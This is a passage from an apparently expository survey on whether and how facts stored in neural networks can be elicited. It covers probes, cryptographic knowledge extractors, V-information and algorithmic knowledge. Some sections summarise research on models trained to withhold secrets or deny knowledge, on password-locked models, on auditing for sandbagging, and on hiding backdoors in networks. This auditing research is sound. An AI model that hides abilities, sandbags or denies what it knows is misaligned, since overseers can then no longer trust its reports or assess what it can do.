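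For 9 percent of the questions, the true answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. The researchers had to add the true answer to the list of candidates themselves to find this out. Choosing the probe's top-ranked answer from the samples alone raised accuracy only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, compared with 32.0 percent when the list also included the true answer. Someone who doesn't know the answer can only supply many candidates. A complete list is manageable for the maker of a bus, but for a person's spouse it would have about 8 billion names, and a probe that ranks the true answer above the wrong answers in a sample might not rank it above all of them.

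The elicitor again needed labels to train the probe, which learned from about 2,000 other questions with known answers, but here labels for facts other than the ones being elicited were enough.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found facts that seemed harder to extract. They trained small language models from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, with one text per person. The models memorised the texts and predicted the first token (a word or part of a word) of each fact with over 99 percent accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half the people and tested them on the other half. The models got almost none of the test questions right, whatever the fine-tuning settings. Even a model with 682 million parameters that had seen each biography 1,350 times failed.

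A probe could read almost nothing about a person's employer from the activations at the person's name. The employer became predictable only at the word just before it in the biography, so the models had attached it to the preceding text instead of to the name. When the training data described each person in five differently worded and ordered biographies, accuracy on the questions rose from 9.7 to 96.6 percent, and the probe could then read nearly everything from the activations at the name.

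Even when fine-tuning fails to make the model answer questions about a person's employer, someone who has the beginning of that person's biography can get the employer by letting the model continue the text. Someone who has only the name and a question cannot. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning may never make such facts available, but this holds only for the way their models had stored the facts and the kinds of fine-tuning they tried.

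Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) later had a more hopeful result in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They made existing language models memorise invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless token and an answer. In "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", for example, Cody Ross is Gene Finley's mother. The model gave the right answer with high probability when the token was present, but almost never when given the name alone. Asked in ordinary words, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 36 percent of the time. One round of fine-tuning on 50 of the facts, with a single form of question, raised this to 76 percent on facts outside that set. In a test on authors, fine-tuning on just one fact with one question was enough to reach about 75 percent.

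The two results are compatible if they depend on how the network stores the fact. Wu and colleagues placed the answer right after the name and the token, while the biographies scattered each person's details over six sentences. Wu and colleagues also started with models that had learned ordinary language, so a little fine-tuning only had to connect the token with a relation the models had already learned. The token works somewhat like a key, but a weak one, because a language model's vocabulary typically has no more than a few hundred thousand tokens and an elicitor could try them all.

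### Models that training has taught to keep a secret

Training can also make a model withhold what it could easily say. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes models that hint at a secret word, follow encrypted instructions, or take the user's gender into account in their advice while denying that they know it. The encrypted instructions are actually written in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters and digits, which anyone can decode because it has no key. The researchers chose Llama 3.1 8B as the auditor for that model because Llama can't read Base64, and a better auditor would have made the test trivial without any change to the audited model.

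The most effective technique was prefilling, in which the auditor wrote the beginning of the model's answer, for example "My secret is:", and the model often completed it. This let the auditor guess the secret more than 90 percent of the time for the gender model and the Base64 model. The auditor knew in advance what sort of secret to look for. With the model that hints at a secret word, most techniques failed when the auditor asked for the word directly. Asking for it in another language worked better, because training had mainly suppressed the English word.

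Looking at activations was less effective, partly because a model can refuse a question without using the secret. The inspector searching the activations for the safe's code could fail for the same reason.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer had already trained them to avoid or misrepresent politically sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen protests, so no secret had to be planted for the experiment. The test used 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts, collected from an uncensored model and checked with another. Three fairly simple methods increased truthful answers most reliably: omitting the usual chat format, showing the model examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning it on general honesty data. None of the methods removed all the falsehoods. When asked to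 judge its own answers, a censored model recognised false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. The questions were deliberately limited to ones the models sometimes answered correctly, so the results provide little evidence about facts that a model never mentions.

Fine-tuning takes more resources than prompting, but it may be the only way to recover some hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to unlock a password-locked model. Rewarding the model for good answers could work without demonstrations, but less reliably. *The Elicitation Game* made the lock stronger with circuit-breaking, which trains the model's internal representations as well as its answers to differ when the password is missing. Prompting still recovered the ability on multiple-choice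 questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on writing code.

In all these cases, the difficulty of extracting a hidden fact is a matter of degree. Someone who fails with a plain question may succeed with different wording, more computation, a probe or some fine-tuning, and none of the studies found a fact that took anything like the 2<sup>128</sup> attempts needed to break a good cipher. But the researchers mostly planted the secrets themselves or already had the answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide their abilities because of goals that emerged in training or because of reasoning in the moment.

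Behavioural tests would also have trouble recognising a fact that was infeasible to recover. Calderon and colleagues would count a fact stored in encrypted form as not encoded if none of their prompts brought it out. It would then be among the 2 to 5 percent of facts that the best models seem never to have learned.

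## Formal definitions that name the observer: usable information and knowledge extractors

Calderon and colleagues' conclusions about what a model has encoded depend on the prompts they tried. Information theorists and cryptographers have looked for definitions that explicitly state the observer's abilities. In information theory, the observer is a set of allowed predictors, and in cryptography, it is an algorithm that must extract a secret from a machine within a time limit.

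### Usable information

Shannon's information theory measures how much a signal helps an ideal observer with unlimited computation predict something. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) keeps this measure but restricts the observer to a set of predictors V, called the predictive family. Each predictor f takes either a signal x or no signal, written ∅, and returns a probability for every value of an unknown quantity Y. Its penalty depends on the probability it gave the true value, and is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1024.

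The V-entropy of Y is the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can reach, with the signal X or without it:

H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) = inf<sub>f ∈ V</sub> E[−log<sub>2</sub> f[x](y)]

H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) = inf<sub>f ∈ V</sub> E[−log<sub>2</sub> f[∅](y)]

Here E is the average over all pairs of signal and true value, and "inf" picks the best that the family can do. The V-information from X to Y is the difference the signal makes:

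I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y | ∅) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues add one condition, which they call optional ignorance. Any prediction that the family can make from some signal must also be available as a fixed prediction that ignores the signal. An observer therefore never does worse with the signal than without it, so V-information is never negative.

If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict the mean of a normal distribution with fixed variance, V-information equals the R² of linear regression multiplied by the total variance of Y. A researcher who trains a linear probe on a network's activations is therefore estimating information relative to a very limited observer.

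A more capable observer can get less usable information from the same signal, because a larger family can lower both entropies and shrink the difference between them. Suppose the diamond is in the vault on 90 percent of nights and a network's activations show plainly whether it is there. An observer who can only give probabilities of 0, 1/2 or 1 has an average penalty of 1 bit without the activations and 0 with them, so the activations hold 1 bit of usable information. An observer who can also give a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of about 0.47 bits without them, so for this observer they hold only about 0.47 bits. The subtraction in the formula leaves out what an observer can predict without the activations. Similarly, an elicitor who can factor the product of two primes does not need the network that stores them.

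### Decryption can create usable information

Processing a signal can increase its V-information, although the data processing inequality rules this out for Shannon information. Xu and colleagues regard the difference as an advantage. They take a text encrypted with RSA and some label that one wants to predict from the text. With unlimited computation and the public key, one can compute the plain text from the encrypted text and vice versa, so both have the same Shannon information about the label. But if V is a class of ordinary language-processing functions and t is decryption, then

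I<sub>V</sub>(t(X) → Y) > I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) ≈ 0.

They make the same argument for images, since the purpose of an image classifier's early layers is to turn the pixels into a form from which a simple last layer can extract the answer.

For a one-bit example, let Y be 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is gone, with both equally likely. The network stores X, an encryption of Y under the scheme that hides a bit m as m + 2r + 101q, where 101 is the secret key and r and q are fresh random numbers. A 1 can be encrypted as 712 or 508, and a 0 as 711. Without X, the best prediction gives each value probability 1/2, for a log loss of 1 bit.

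Someone with the key divides by 101 and checks whether the remainder is odd. For 712 the remainder is 5, so the bit is 1, and for 711 it is 4, so the bit is 0. This predictor is always right and certain, so its penalty is 0 and X holds 1 bit of usable information for it.

The ciphertext's last digit doesn't reveal the bit to someone without the key, because 101q is odd half the time, which makes the ciphertext odd half the time whatever the bit is. If the numbers are of realistic size and the encryption is secure, no efficient predictor that lacks the key is right noticeably more than half the time. Even one that was right 51 percent of the time would gain only about 0.0003 bits.

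| Predictive family V | Penalty without X | Penalty with X | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All functions (Shannon's observer) | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Fixed guesses and the decoder with key 101 built in | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Fast programs that an inspector can write without the key | 1 | about 1 | about 0 |
| All short, fast programs | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |

If the engineer decrypts X and gives the inspector the result, even the simplest program can read the answer, and the inspector's usable information rises from about 0 to 1 bit.

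The value of 1 bit in the first row assumes that the key stays fixed while the bits and the random numbers vary. If the key were also random and unknown, one ciphertext might not determine the bit, even for Shannon's observer. For instance, if the key were 71, the ciphertext 712 would be 0 + 2 × 1 + 71 × 10, which decrypts to 0. But when a network holds many ciphertexts, they all use the same key, and the observer could soon rule out a wrong key because it would leave large remainders.

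### Running cost and search cost

The last row of the table looks wrong for an encrypted fact. "Divide by 101 and check whether the remainder is odd" is a short program that runs in well under a millisecond, so it belongs to the family of all short, fast programs whether or not anyone has thought of it. The V-entropy is the lowest penalty that any predictor in the family achieves, and the formula has no term for the work of finding that predictor.

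A decoder can be fast to run but infeasible to find. For a good cipher with a 128-bit key, running the decoder takes trivial time, while finding it takes around 10<sup>22</sup> years on one processor core. If a definition requires only that a fast decoder exists, every encrypted fact counts as known to everyone. If it requires that the elicitor can find the decoder within the budget, the fact counts as known to the engineer but not to the inspector. V-information gives the inspector's answer of about 0 only if V excludes the decoder for a reason other than its speed.

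In some cases the two kinds of definition agree. Xu and colleagues point out that if V contains the functions computable in polynomial time and h is a one-way function, then X holds far more usable information about h(X) than h(X) holds about X. Suppose X is a pair of large primes, drawn afresh each time, and h multiplies them. As far as anyone knows, no short secret makes it easy to factor every such product, so no fast decoder exists for all of them. The owner's fixed RSA key is different because one private exponent decrypts every message sent to that key. A fast decoder therefore exists, and the only obstacle is finding it.

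In practice, researchers estimate V-information by training a model, so the difficulty of finding a good model does affect the estimate. To measure how much usable information a text holds for a language model, Frey and Ethayarajh fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once with the text and once without it, and compare the penalties. They acknowledge that training may not find the best model in the family and that their estimate assumes it does. A network with 8 billion weights almost certainly could hold a decryption routine and the right key. Under the definition, encrypted text would then hold plenty of usable information for the Llama family, but an estimate obtained by training would be close to zero because gradient descent would not find the key.

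Xu and colleagues also prove that an estimate of V-information from examples gets close to the true value given enough of them. The number needed depends on how flexible the family is. The guarantee covers how many examples are needed, but not how long the computation takes. Suppose an inspector has 200 correctly labelled ciphertexts of single bits. A wrong 128-bit key would get all 200 right with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>200</sup>, so the expected number of wrong keys that fit is 2<sup>−72</sup>. The examples are enough to identify the correct key, but trying the keys would still take the 10<sup>22</sup> years.

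### A program that exists but that nobody can write

Cryptographers have the same difficulty with hash functions, as Rogaway (2007) discusses in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*. A hash function with n-bit hashes is collision-resistant if nobody can find two different strings with the same hash. There are 2<sup>n+1</sup> − 1 strings of at most n bits and only 2<sup>n</sup> possible hashes, so two of those strings must have the same hash. A program that prints such a pair is short and fast, so an efficient algorithm for finding collisions exists for any hash function, even if no human can write it down.

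Rogaway says people use "collision resistance" to mean that there is "no efficient algorithm known to man" for finding two inputs with the same hash. Collision resistance is therefore a claim about what people know at a particular time. One of his examples is NIST's hash function SHA-1. In 2017, ten years after his paper, researchers published two files with the same SHA-1 hash. A program that prints those files had always existed in the mathematical sense, and from then on anyone could write it.

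The traditional solution is to replace the single hash function with a large family of functions. The attacker fixes an algorithm, then someone draws one function from the family at random and announces it. Any collision built into the algorithm will almost always be for a different function. Rogaway objects that NIST never said it had drawn SHA-1 at random from a family, and that it isn't clear what other functions the family would contain.

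Rogaway proposes to keep the single hash function and change the form of the theorems. Cryptographers usually state that if an effective attack on a protocol exists, then an effective method of finding collisions exists. For a single hash function this is trivially true, because such a method exists whether or not there is an attack. Rogaway's version is that anyone who knows an attack on the protocol also knows a way to find collisions, and the proof must give the procedure for turning the attack into a collision-finding method. In a still stronger version, the person only has to be able to run the attack, for example on a sealed device, without understanding it.

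Suppose a signature scheme hashes a message and signs the hash, and an attacker who can request signatures on messages of their choice forges one on a new message. If the new message has the same hash as an earlier one, the two messages form a collision. If its hash is new, the attacker has signed a hash that the key's owner never signed, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. Rogaway's proof turns this argument into two explicit programs that run the attacker, one to output the collision and the other to output the forged signature. The two programs' chances of success add up to at least the attacker's.

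Both solutions carry over to encrypted facts. The traditional one works well for the safe's code, because the owner drew the key at random. If the inspector must fix a decoding program before the draw, a program with a built-in key has only a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of being right. But when ordinary training has left a fact in a form that is hard to decode, nobody drew a key, and treating the random numbers used in training as the draw is as artificial as supposing that NIST picked SHA-1 at random. Rogaway's approach fits this case better. It requires the elicitor to have an actual decoder, or an explicit recipe for getting one, so the verdict may change from one year to the next.

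The safe's code is also one fixed number, so a predictor that always outputs 2750 has no penalty even without the network. If V contains that predictor, the V-information is 0. Frey and Ethayarajh use an extension, pointwise V-information, which applies to a single value. It is the penalty of the best predictor without the signal minus the penalty of the best predictor with it. If we assume the owner chose the code at random from ten thousand possibilities, the best predictor without the network gives 2750 a probability of 1/10,000, and the engineer's decoder gives it a probability of 1. The network then supplies about 13.3 bits. This result depends on the assumed distribution, so one still has to specify what the observer thought possible beforehand.

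### Knowledge extractors

Cryptographers also had to decide what it means for a machine to know something, because they wanted machines to prove that they know a secret without giving it away. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff founded the study of such proofs in the 1980s. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (1992), Bellare and Goldreich argue that the definitions in common use had gaps and give one that closes them.

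Bellare and Goldreich's setting has two parties, a prover and a verifier, who exchange messages about a public statement x until the verifier accepts or rejects. A secret that fits the statement is called a witness. If the statement is the number 8051, for example, a witness is the pair of factors 83 and 97. If the verifier accepts, the prover should know a witness, and they take this to mean that someone could modify the prover so that it outputs one. The modification is an algorithm called a knowledge extractor. It receives x and may use the prover as a black box, submitting any beginning of a conversation and getting back the prover's next message.

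Let p(x) be the probability that the prover convinces the verifier. The definition allows for a knowledge error κ(x), which is roughly the chance that the verifier accepts a prover who doesn't know a witness. Whenever p(x) is greater than κ(x), the extractor must output a witness within an average number of steps of at most

|x|<sup>a</sup> / (p(x) − κ(x)),

where |x| is the length of the statement and a is a constant. Suppose the top of the fraction is a million and the knowledge error is 0. From a prover who always convinces the verifier, the extractor must get a witness in a million steps on average, and from one who succeeds one time in a hundred it has a hundred million.

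The sliding scale was the main improvement on earlier definitions, which required an extractor only for provers whose chance of success stayed above one divided by some fixed polynomial in the length of x. But a prover may succeed with probability 1/n on some statements of length n, 1/n² on others, 1/n³ on others, and so on. No single polynomial covers all of these cases, yet the prover's chance of success isn't negligible. Bellare and Goldreich describe a protocol in which Alice sends Bob the solution to a puzzle only if he has convinced her that he already has it. She should be giving nothing away, but the earlier definitions can't be used to prove that when Bob is a prover of this kind.

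They also require one extractor that works for every prover. If each prover could have its own extractor, that extractor could have the prover's private information built in, just as a collision finder can have a collision built in. The extractor also doesn't receive the prover's private input or random numbers, since the definition is meant to capture what the interaction demonstrates to an outsider.

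### Schnorr's protocol with small numbers

The standard example of a proof of knowledge is Schnorr's protocol. A small version uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat every eleven steps because 2<sup>11</sup> = 2048 leaves remainder 1. Exponents can therefore be added and multiplied modulo 11. The prover's secret is 7, and the public statement is 2<sup>7</sup> mod 23, which is 13. Anyone can recover this secret by trying all eleven exponents, but as far as anyone knows, recovering the exponent is infeasible when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

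1. The prover draws a random number called a nonce, here 3, and sends 2<sup>3</sup> = 8.
2. The verifier sends a random challenge between 0 and 10, here 2.
3. The prover responds with the nonce plus the challenge times the secret, modulo 11. That is 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, which leaves 6.
4. The verifier checks that 2<sup>6</sup> equals 8 × 13<sup>2</sup> modulo 23. Both sides are 18, so it accepts.

The verifier learns nothing about the secret from this, because it could have produced such a conversation alone by choosing the numbers in a different order. It picks the challenge 2 and a random response, say 9, and then works out the first message that makes the check succeed. That message is 18, since 2<sup>9</sup> and 18 × 13<sup>2</sup> both leave remainder 6. The numbers 18, 2 and 9 form a valid conversation, made without the secret. Conversations made this way have the same probabilities as real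 ones, as long as the verifier chooses its challenges at random.

The extractor can do something that the verifier can't. After receiving the response 6 to the challenge 2, it takes the prover back to the moment after its first message and sends the challenge 5 instead. The nonce is still 3, so the response is 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, which leaves 5. The extractor now has two equations with the same nonce:

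6 = 3 + 2 × 7 and 5 = 3 + 5 × 7 (mod 11).

The extractor isn't given the nonce, 3, or the secret, 7, but it can remove the nonce by subtracting one equation from the other. The responses differ by 1 and the challenges by −3, so the secret is 1 divided by −3. Modulo 11, −3 is the same as 8, and 8 × 7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1, so the secret is 7.

Bellare and Goldreich observe that all the extractors they know of work by collecting several related conversations that the verifier would accept. If the protocol reveals nothing about the secret, one conversation can't be enough to extract it, because anyone who watched that conversation could then do the same.

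The verifier and the extractor exchange the same kind of messages with the same prover, and neither can see inside it. The difference is that the extractor can return the prover to an earlier state, which cryptographers call rewinding. This lets it get two responses and compute the secret from them with a division, whereas the verifier could not compute the secret from one conversation in a thousand years. A definition of an elicitor's access therefore has to specify whether the elicitor can rewind the machine, as well as whether it can see the weights.

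For neural networks, rewinding is often easy. Suppose a network proves its identity with Schnorr's protocol and its weights contain the secret. Anyone who has a copy can save its state, run it twice from the same point with different challenges, and compute the secret. Obfuscating the weights would not prevent this, because the extractor needs only the responses. Even a user without a copy may be able to extract the secret. Many chat services send the network the whole conversation again with every new message, which is close to the access Bellare and Goldreich give their extractor. If the network derives its nonce from the opening of the conversation, a user who submits the same opening with two different challenges gets the two responses the extractor needs.

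### A test that only a knower can pass

Christiano and colleagues inferred that the SmartVault's predictor knows about tampering from its success at predicting the footage, but they made an exception for a giant lookup table. In a proof of knowledge, the verifier also infers that the prover knows a fact from its success at a test, but in Schnorr's protocol this inference holds even for a table. If the table lists the correct responses to the challenges 2 and 5 after the first message 8, anyone who reads both entries can compute the secret, 7. The same is true of any mechanism that can answer two challenges after the same first message, because the two responses determine the secret with little computation.

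A prover without the secret can prepare for only one challenge. For example, it can guess that the challenge will be 2, send 18 and have the response 9 ready. The guess is right one time in eleven, so the knowledge error of the small version is 1/11. Bellare and Goldreich show that repeating a protocol sequentially reduces the error almost as fast as multiplying together the errors of the individual runs. Six repetitions reduce it from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 1.8 million.

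Nobody has a test of this kind for facts about diamonds. The verifier in Schnorr's protocol can check a response because arithmetic ties the public number 13 to the secret, whereas the owners of the vault have only footage. Bellare and Goldreich's definition also covers only knowledge that a machine demonstrates in the interaction, which is a serious limitation when the knowledge is latent. A network that holds the safe's code and the key but refuses to take part never convinces the verifier, so the definition requires nothing of the extractor.

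### One message and nothing to rewind

Rewinding requires a conversation with at least one challenge. If a machine produces only one output, there is no earlier point at which to ask it something else. In some cases, cryptographers would still like to say that such a machine could not have produced its output without knowing a certain secret.

Damgård's knowledge-of-exponent assumption is the best-known attempt. Suppose a program is given the numbers 2 and 16 and must output two numbers that are the same power of each, modulo 23. The pair 13 and 18 is correct because they are the seventh powers of 2 and 16. When the numbers are large, the only known way to produce such a pair is to pick an exponent and raise both numbers to it. The assumption is that for any program that outputs a correct pair, there is an extractor that outputs the exponent. The extractor may depend on the program's code.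 Functions with this property that are also hard to reverse are called extractable one-way functions.

In *On the Existence of Extractable One-Way Functions*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2016) show that whether such functions can exist depends on what else the program has been given. They consider common auxiliary input, a string z that both the program and the extractor receive. The extractor has to be fixed before anyone chooses z. They prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no extractable one-way function works for common auxiliary input of arbitrary polynomial length.

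In the proof, z is an obfuscated program that contains a secret key k. When it receives the numbers 2 and 16, it uses k to compute a random-looking exponent from them, say 7, and prints 13 and 18. A machine that holds z can get a correct pair by running it. The extractor has the same z and the same two numbers, and it must output 7.

Suppose the extractor could recover the exponent 7. The step that Christiano and colleagues used to hide a backdoor also works here. We can replace z with the obfuscation of an equivalent program that contains a punctured key and has the pair 13 and 18 written into it as the answer for the inputs 2 and 16. The extractor can't distinguish the two versions, so it must still succeed. But it no longer has the exponent in any usable form, so it would have to recover 7 from 13 and 18 alone, which is infeasible for a one-way function with numbers of realistic size.

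The exponent is therefore "actually known, but only by an underlying obfuscated computation", as Bitansky and colleagues put it. Someone who kept the key k can compute 7 immediately, without reversing anything. So extraction fails for an outside observer but succeeds for the program's author, although both have the same obfuscated program.

*Indistinguishability Obfuscation vs. Auxiliary-Input Extractable Functions* (Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues, 2013), the earlier version of the paper, concludes that the knowledge-of-exponent assumption is then false for programs with auxiliary input. The journal version adds that Damgård's original assumption allowed only individual auxiliary input, meaning that the extractor may have different advice from the program. If the program's advice is obfuscated code, the extractor's advice can be the same code before obfuscation. The proof does not rule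 out such an extractor. But, as with the decoder that has the key built in, the extractor may exist without the inspector who needs it having any way to find it.

The result also relies on a rather contrived common input z. Bitansky and colleagues leave open whether extraction could always work when z comes from a harmless source, such as random bits.

Their paper also contains a positive result, for machines whose auxiliary input is shorter than a limit fixed in advance. It uses a generator that stretches an n-bit seed into a 2n-bit string that looks random, and it counts as the secret any program of at most n bits that prints the string. There are fewer than 2<sup>n+1</sup> such programs and 2<sup>2n</sup> strings, so hardly any string has one. Because the generator's outputs look random, nobody should be able to find such a program for a string that came from a random seed. But if a cheating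 machine prints such a string, and its code together with everything it has been given fits into n bits, then the code and inputs together are such a program. The extractor outputs them without having to analyze them, so obfuscating the code doesn't prevent extraction.

Turning this into a working construction requires further assumptions, because someone has to be able to check quickly what a slow program would print. The length limit would also be inconvenient for neural networks. For the model with 8 billion weights, n would have to be at least the total number of bits in the weights, and a single output would take up 32 gigabytes.

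### Knowledge measured by the machine's own effort

Bellare and Goldreich's definition counts each call to the prover as one step for the extractor, however long the prover takes to answer. They chose this partly so that the definition would cover the knowledge of machines with unlimited computing power. Such a machine may know things that nobody else could work out in any reasonable time.

This can credit a machine with knowledge that it hadn't acquired yet. Suppose a prover in Schnorr's protocol starts without the secret. It guesses that the challenge will be 2, sends 18 and has the response 9 ready. If it gets a different challenge, it searches for the secret for a year and then answers correctly. For the challenge 5, it eventually finds the secret, 7, and responds with 8. It always convinces the verifier. The extractor rewinds it, collects the responses 9 and 8, and computes 7 in a few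 steps, not counting the prover's year of search. By the definition, the prover knows the secret even in the one conversation in eleven where it guesses the challenge correctly and finishes in a second without searching.

Halevi and Micali (1998), in *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, tightened the definition by requiring extraction to take time comparable to the prover's own running time. Pass (2006), in *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge*, a thesis based on joint work with Micali, objects that the comparison uses the prover's average time. His example is a prover that takes n<sup>50</sup> steps in one percent of conversations and n steps in the rest. For n = 100 the average is about 10<sup>98</sup> steps, so an extraction that long would count as comparable, even though the prover takes only 100 steps in 99 percent of conversations.

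Pass therefore sets the limit separately for each conversation. In a precise proof of knowledge, a prover that spent t steps in a conversation that convinced the verifier could have computed the witness in about the same time, say 2t steps. The prover that succeeded by a lucky guess fails this standard in its one-second conversation, since it could not have computed the witness in two seconds.

The same concern applies to what a verifier learns. The usual guarantee is that a verifier gains nothing it couldn't have computed in polynomial time. Pass points out that this protects only facts that are hard to compute. Suppose a researcher has done a lot of computing to find a correlation in a large public database, and wants to prove it exists without helping anyone find others. Those might also take only polynomial time to find, so the proof could reveal them without breaking the usual guarantee.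 Under Pass's definition, a verifier that learns something from the conversation in t steps could have learned it alone in about 2t. The definition would therefore be useful even if P = NP, when every secret that can be checked quickly would also be easy to find.

Rewinding makes such precision hard to achieve. Pass describes a well-known protocol in which the procedure that reconstructs the conversation runs the verifier n² times. If the verifier is slow in one percent of its runs, then for n = 100 about a hundred of the 10,000 runs will be slow, even when the real conversation was quick. He proves that procedures that treat the verifier as a black box can be precise only in trivial cases. His own constructions first gather some information about how long the verifier tends to take and then adjust for it.

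A precise definition of what a neural network knows would limit the extractor's computation according to how much the network itself uses. If a network answers in a second and an extractor needs a year of the network's computing time to get a related fact out of it, then by that definition the network did not know the fact when it answered. Christiano and colleagues set a similar limit for a practical reason, allowing an elicitation method only about as much computation as the original system used.

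## Taking the network itself as the observer

Pass's definition limits an extractor to roughly the amount of computation that the machine itself used. Another proposal treats the network as its own extractor. The network then knows a fact if its later computation can read and use the fact, regardless of whether outsiders can. If an engineer finds a slip of paper with the key to the safe's note, what the network knows does not change.

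Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge that come close to treating the network as the observer. They ask whether some feature of the SmartVault's predictor tracks tampering and helps the predictor score well, which it can only do if later layers use it. By these signs, the predictor could know about the tampering even if no human ever finds a way to extract that information.

### What an agent's own algorithm can answer

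*Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1994) formalizes this idea in logic, distinguishing implicit from explicit knowledge. An agent's local state contains all the information it has access to at a given moment. The agent implicitly knows a statement φ if φ is true in every situation in which the agent would be in that state. By this standard, anyone who has seen the number 8051 implicitly knows its factors.

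For explicit knowledge, the local state has two parts, an algorithm A and data ℓ. The algorithm takes a statement and the data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, and "?" means that it can't work out whether it knows φ. The agent explicitly knows φ if

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

Halpern and colleagues apply this to encryption. An agent with the secret key has an efficient way to decrypt a message, so it explicitly knows what the message contains. Without the key, an agent knows this only implicitly, which would probably be of no practical use.

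The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state, because otherwise every question would be too easy. For any yes-or-no question, either a program that always answers "Yes" or one that always answers "No" is right, and anyone can run both. But an agent doesn't have an algorithm for the question unless it knows which of the two to use. Similarly, a decoder with the right key built in exists for every ciphertext, but it counts only if the agent contains it.

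The definition carries over to neural networks if we treat the weights as the algorithm and the activations as the data. An algorithm may answer "Yes" when φ is false, so Halpern and colleagues describe explicit knowledge as a kind of belief unless the algorithm is sound, meaning its definite answers are always correct. For example, if a network reports every night that the diamond is in the vault, and on some nights it isn't, the network doesn't know where the diamond is even on the nights when its report is correct.

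The algorithm must also finish within one round, the model's basic unit of activity. If it needs longer, its work has to be split over several successive states. For a language model, a round could be one pass through the layers. A fact that the language model can work out only by writing several sentences of reasoning would then become explicit partway through the answer. On this reading, the models that Calderon and colleagues tested did not explicitly know the facts they recovered by reasoning until they had reasoned their way to them.

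### Explicit information

Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, also appeals to computation, measuring how explicit information is by how much computing a particular system must do to get at it. He was arguing against the classical view, held by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, that a mind represents something explicitly if it contains a distinct symbol for it. On Kirsh's measure, "the fifth root of 3125" is a less explicit way of writing 5 than "5" is, but the difference shrinks for someone who has memorised the powers of five.

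One of his conditions, according to Steiner's *Mental Explicitness* (2005), is that the system can read the symbol in constant time, meaning a fixed number of steps however large the problem. The plain digits 2750 in a network's activations could meet this condition. An RSA ciphertext doesn't, even for the owner of the private key, because decryption takes longer as the key gets longer. So the key holder can easily make the code explicit, but the ciphertext itself is never explicit.

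Steiner objects that this describes what a system can do, when the question was what it contains. A memory that I could retrieve and one that I am using right now would both count as explicit, although they are in different physical states. Information sealed inside one part of the mind, such as an early stage of vision, would not count, even though it affects what the person does. His own definition requires a distinct structure whose function at that moment is to carry the information. The structure may be spread over many neurons and may share some of them with other structures.

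The proposal that a network knows what its later computation *can* use follows Kirsh on the first point, so a network that can decrypt the safe's note knows the code even before it receives the question. Someone who cares about what the network is doing at that moment would also want Steiner's stricter condition.

### The objection to outside decoding

Neuroscientists often record a person's brain activity and train a classifier to infer from it what the person was looking at. If the classifier succeeds, they tend to conclude that the recorded region represents what they decoded. In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016), de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues object that successful decoding shows what the experimenter can read, while the main question for neuroscience is what the rest of the brain can read.

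They go back to Shannon's theory, which has a receiver as well as a transmitter and a channel. In a thermostat, a wire carries current from the temperature gauge to the heater. One heater might run for as long as the current flows, and another might switch on or off each time a pulse arrives. The meaning of the current therefore depends on the heater, and nobody can determine it by measuring the wire alone. They also use encryption as an example.

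A well-known result shows how the two kinds of receiver can differ. Scanners measure the brain in small blocks, which typically contain about 40,000 neurons each in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. Each block responds only slightly more to some line directions than to others, but a classifier that combines blocks from the whole region can identify the direction a person saw. The next stage of vision takes its input from much smaller patches, so de-Wit and colleagues doubt that anything there could combine the signals the way the classifier does. They also mention a patient, AG, who has lost sight in a large part of his visual field although his visual cortex contains a normal-looking map of it.

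The objection applies equally to probes on neural networks. A probe can combine a whole layer's activations using weights that a researcher fitted for the purpose, and later parts of the network may not combine them that way. Probes recovered true answers from models trained to make errors when "Bob" appeared in the prompt, which shows that the truth was recoverable on those inputs but not that the models used it there.

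However, de-Wit and colleagues accept that the experimenter is sometimes the right receiver, for example in lie detection or in checking whether a coma patient is conscious. The SmartVault's owners want to read the predictor for a similar reason, and for their purpose it doesn't matter whether the predictor combines its activations in the same way as their method does.

### The same bit, used and unused

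In *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, a philosophical paper about David Hume and how people learn about causes, Wu (2026) constructs two tiny systems to show the difference between information that can be recovered from a system and information that the system uses. The task has a hidden bit θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the right answer for an input bit x is x XOR θ. For example, the task could be to predict whether a lamp is on when its switch may be wired the wrong way round. Here x is 1 if the switch is up, the answer is 1 if the lamp is on, and θ is 1 if the wiring is reversed.

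Each system gets one example, which determines θ. If the switch was down and the lamp was on, the wiring is reversed. Both systems store θ correctly in a register p and report it correctly when asked how likely it is that the wiring is reversed. They differ only in how they predict the lamp. System A computes x XOR p, while system B outputs x without using p.

| System | Report about θ | Prediction for x | Usable information about θ in the register | Error rate of predictions |
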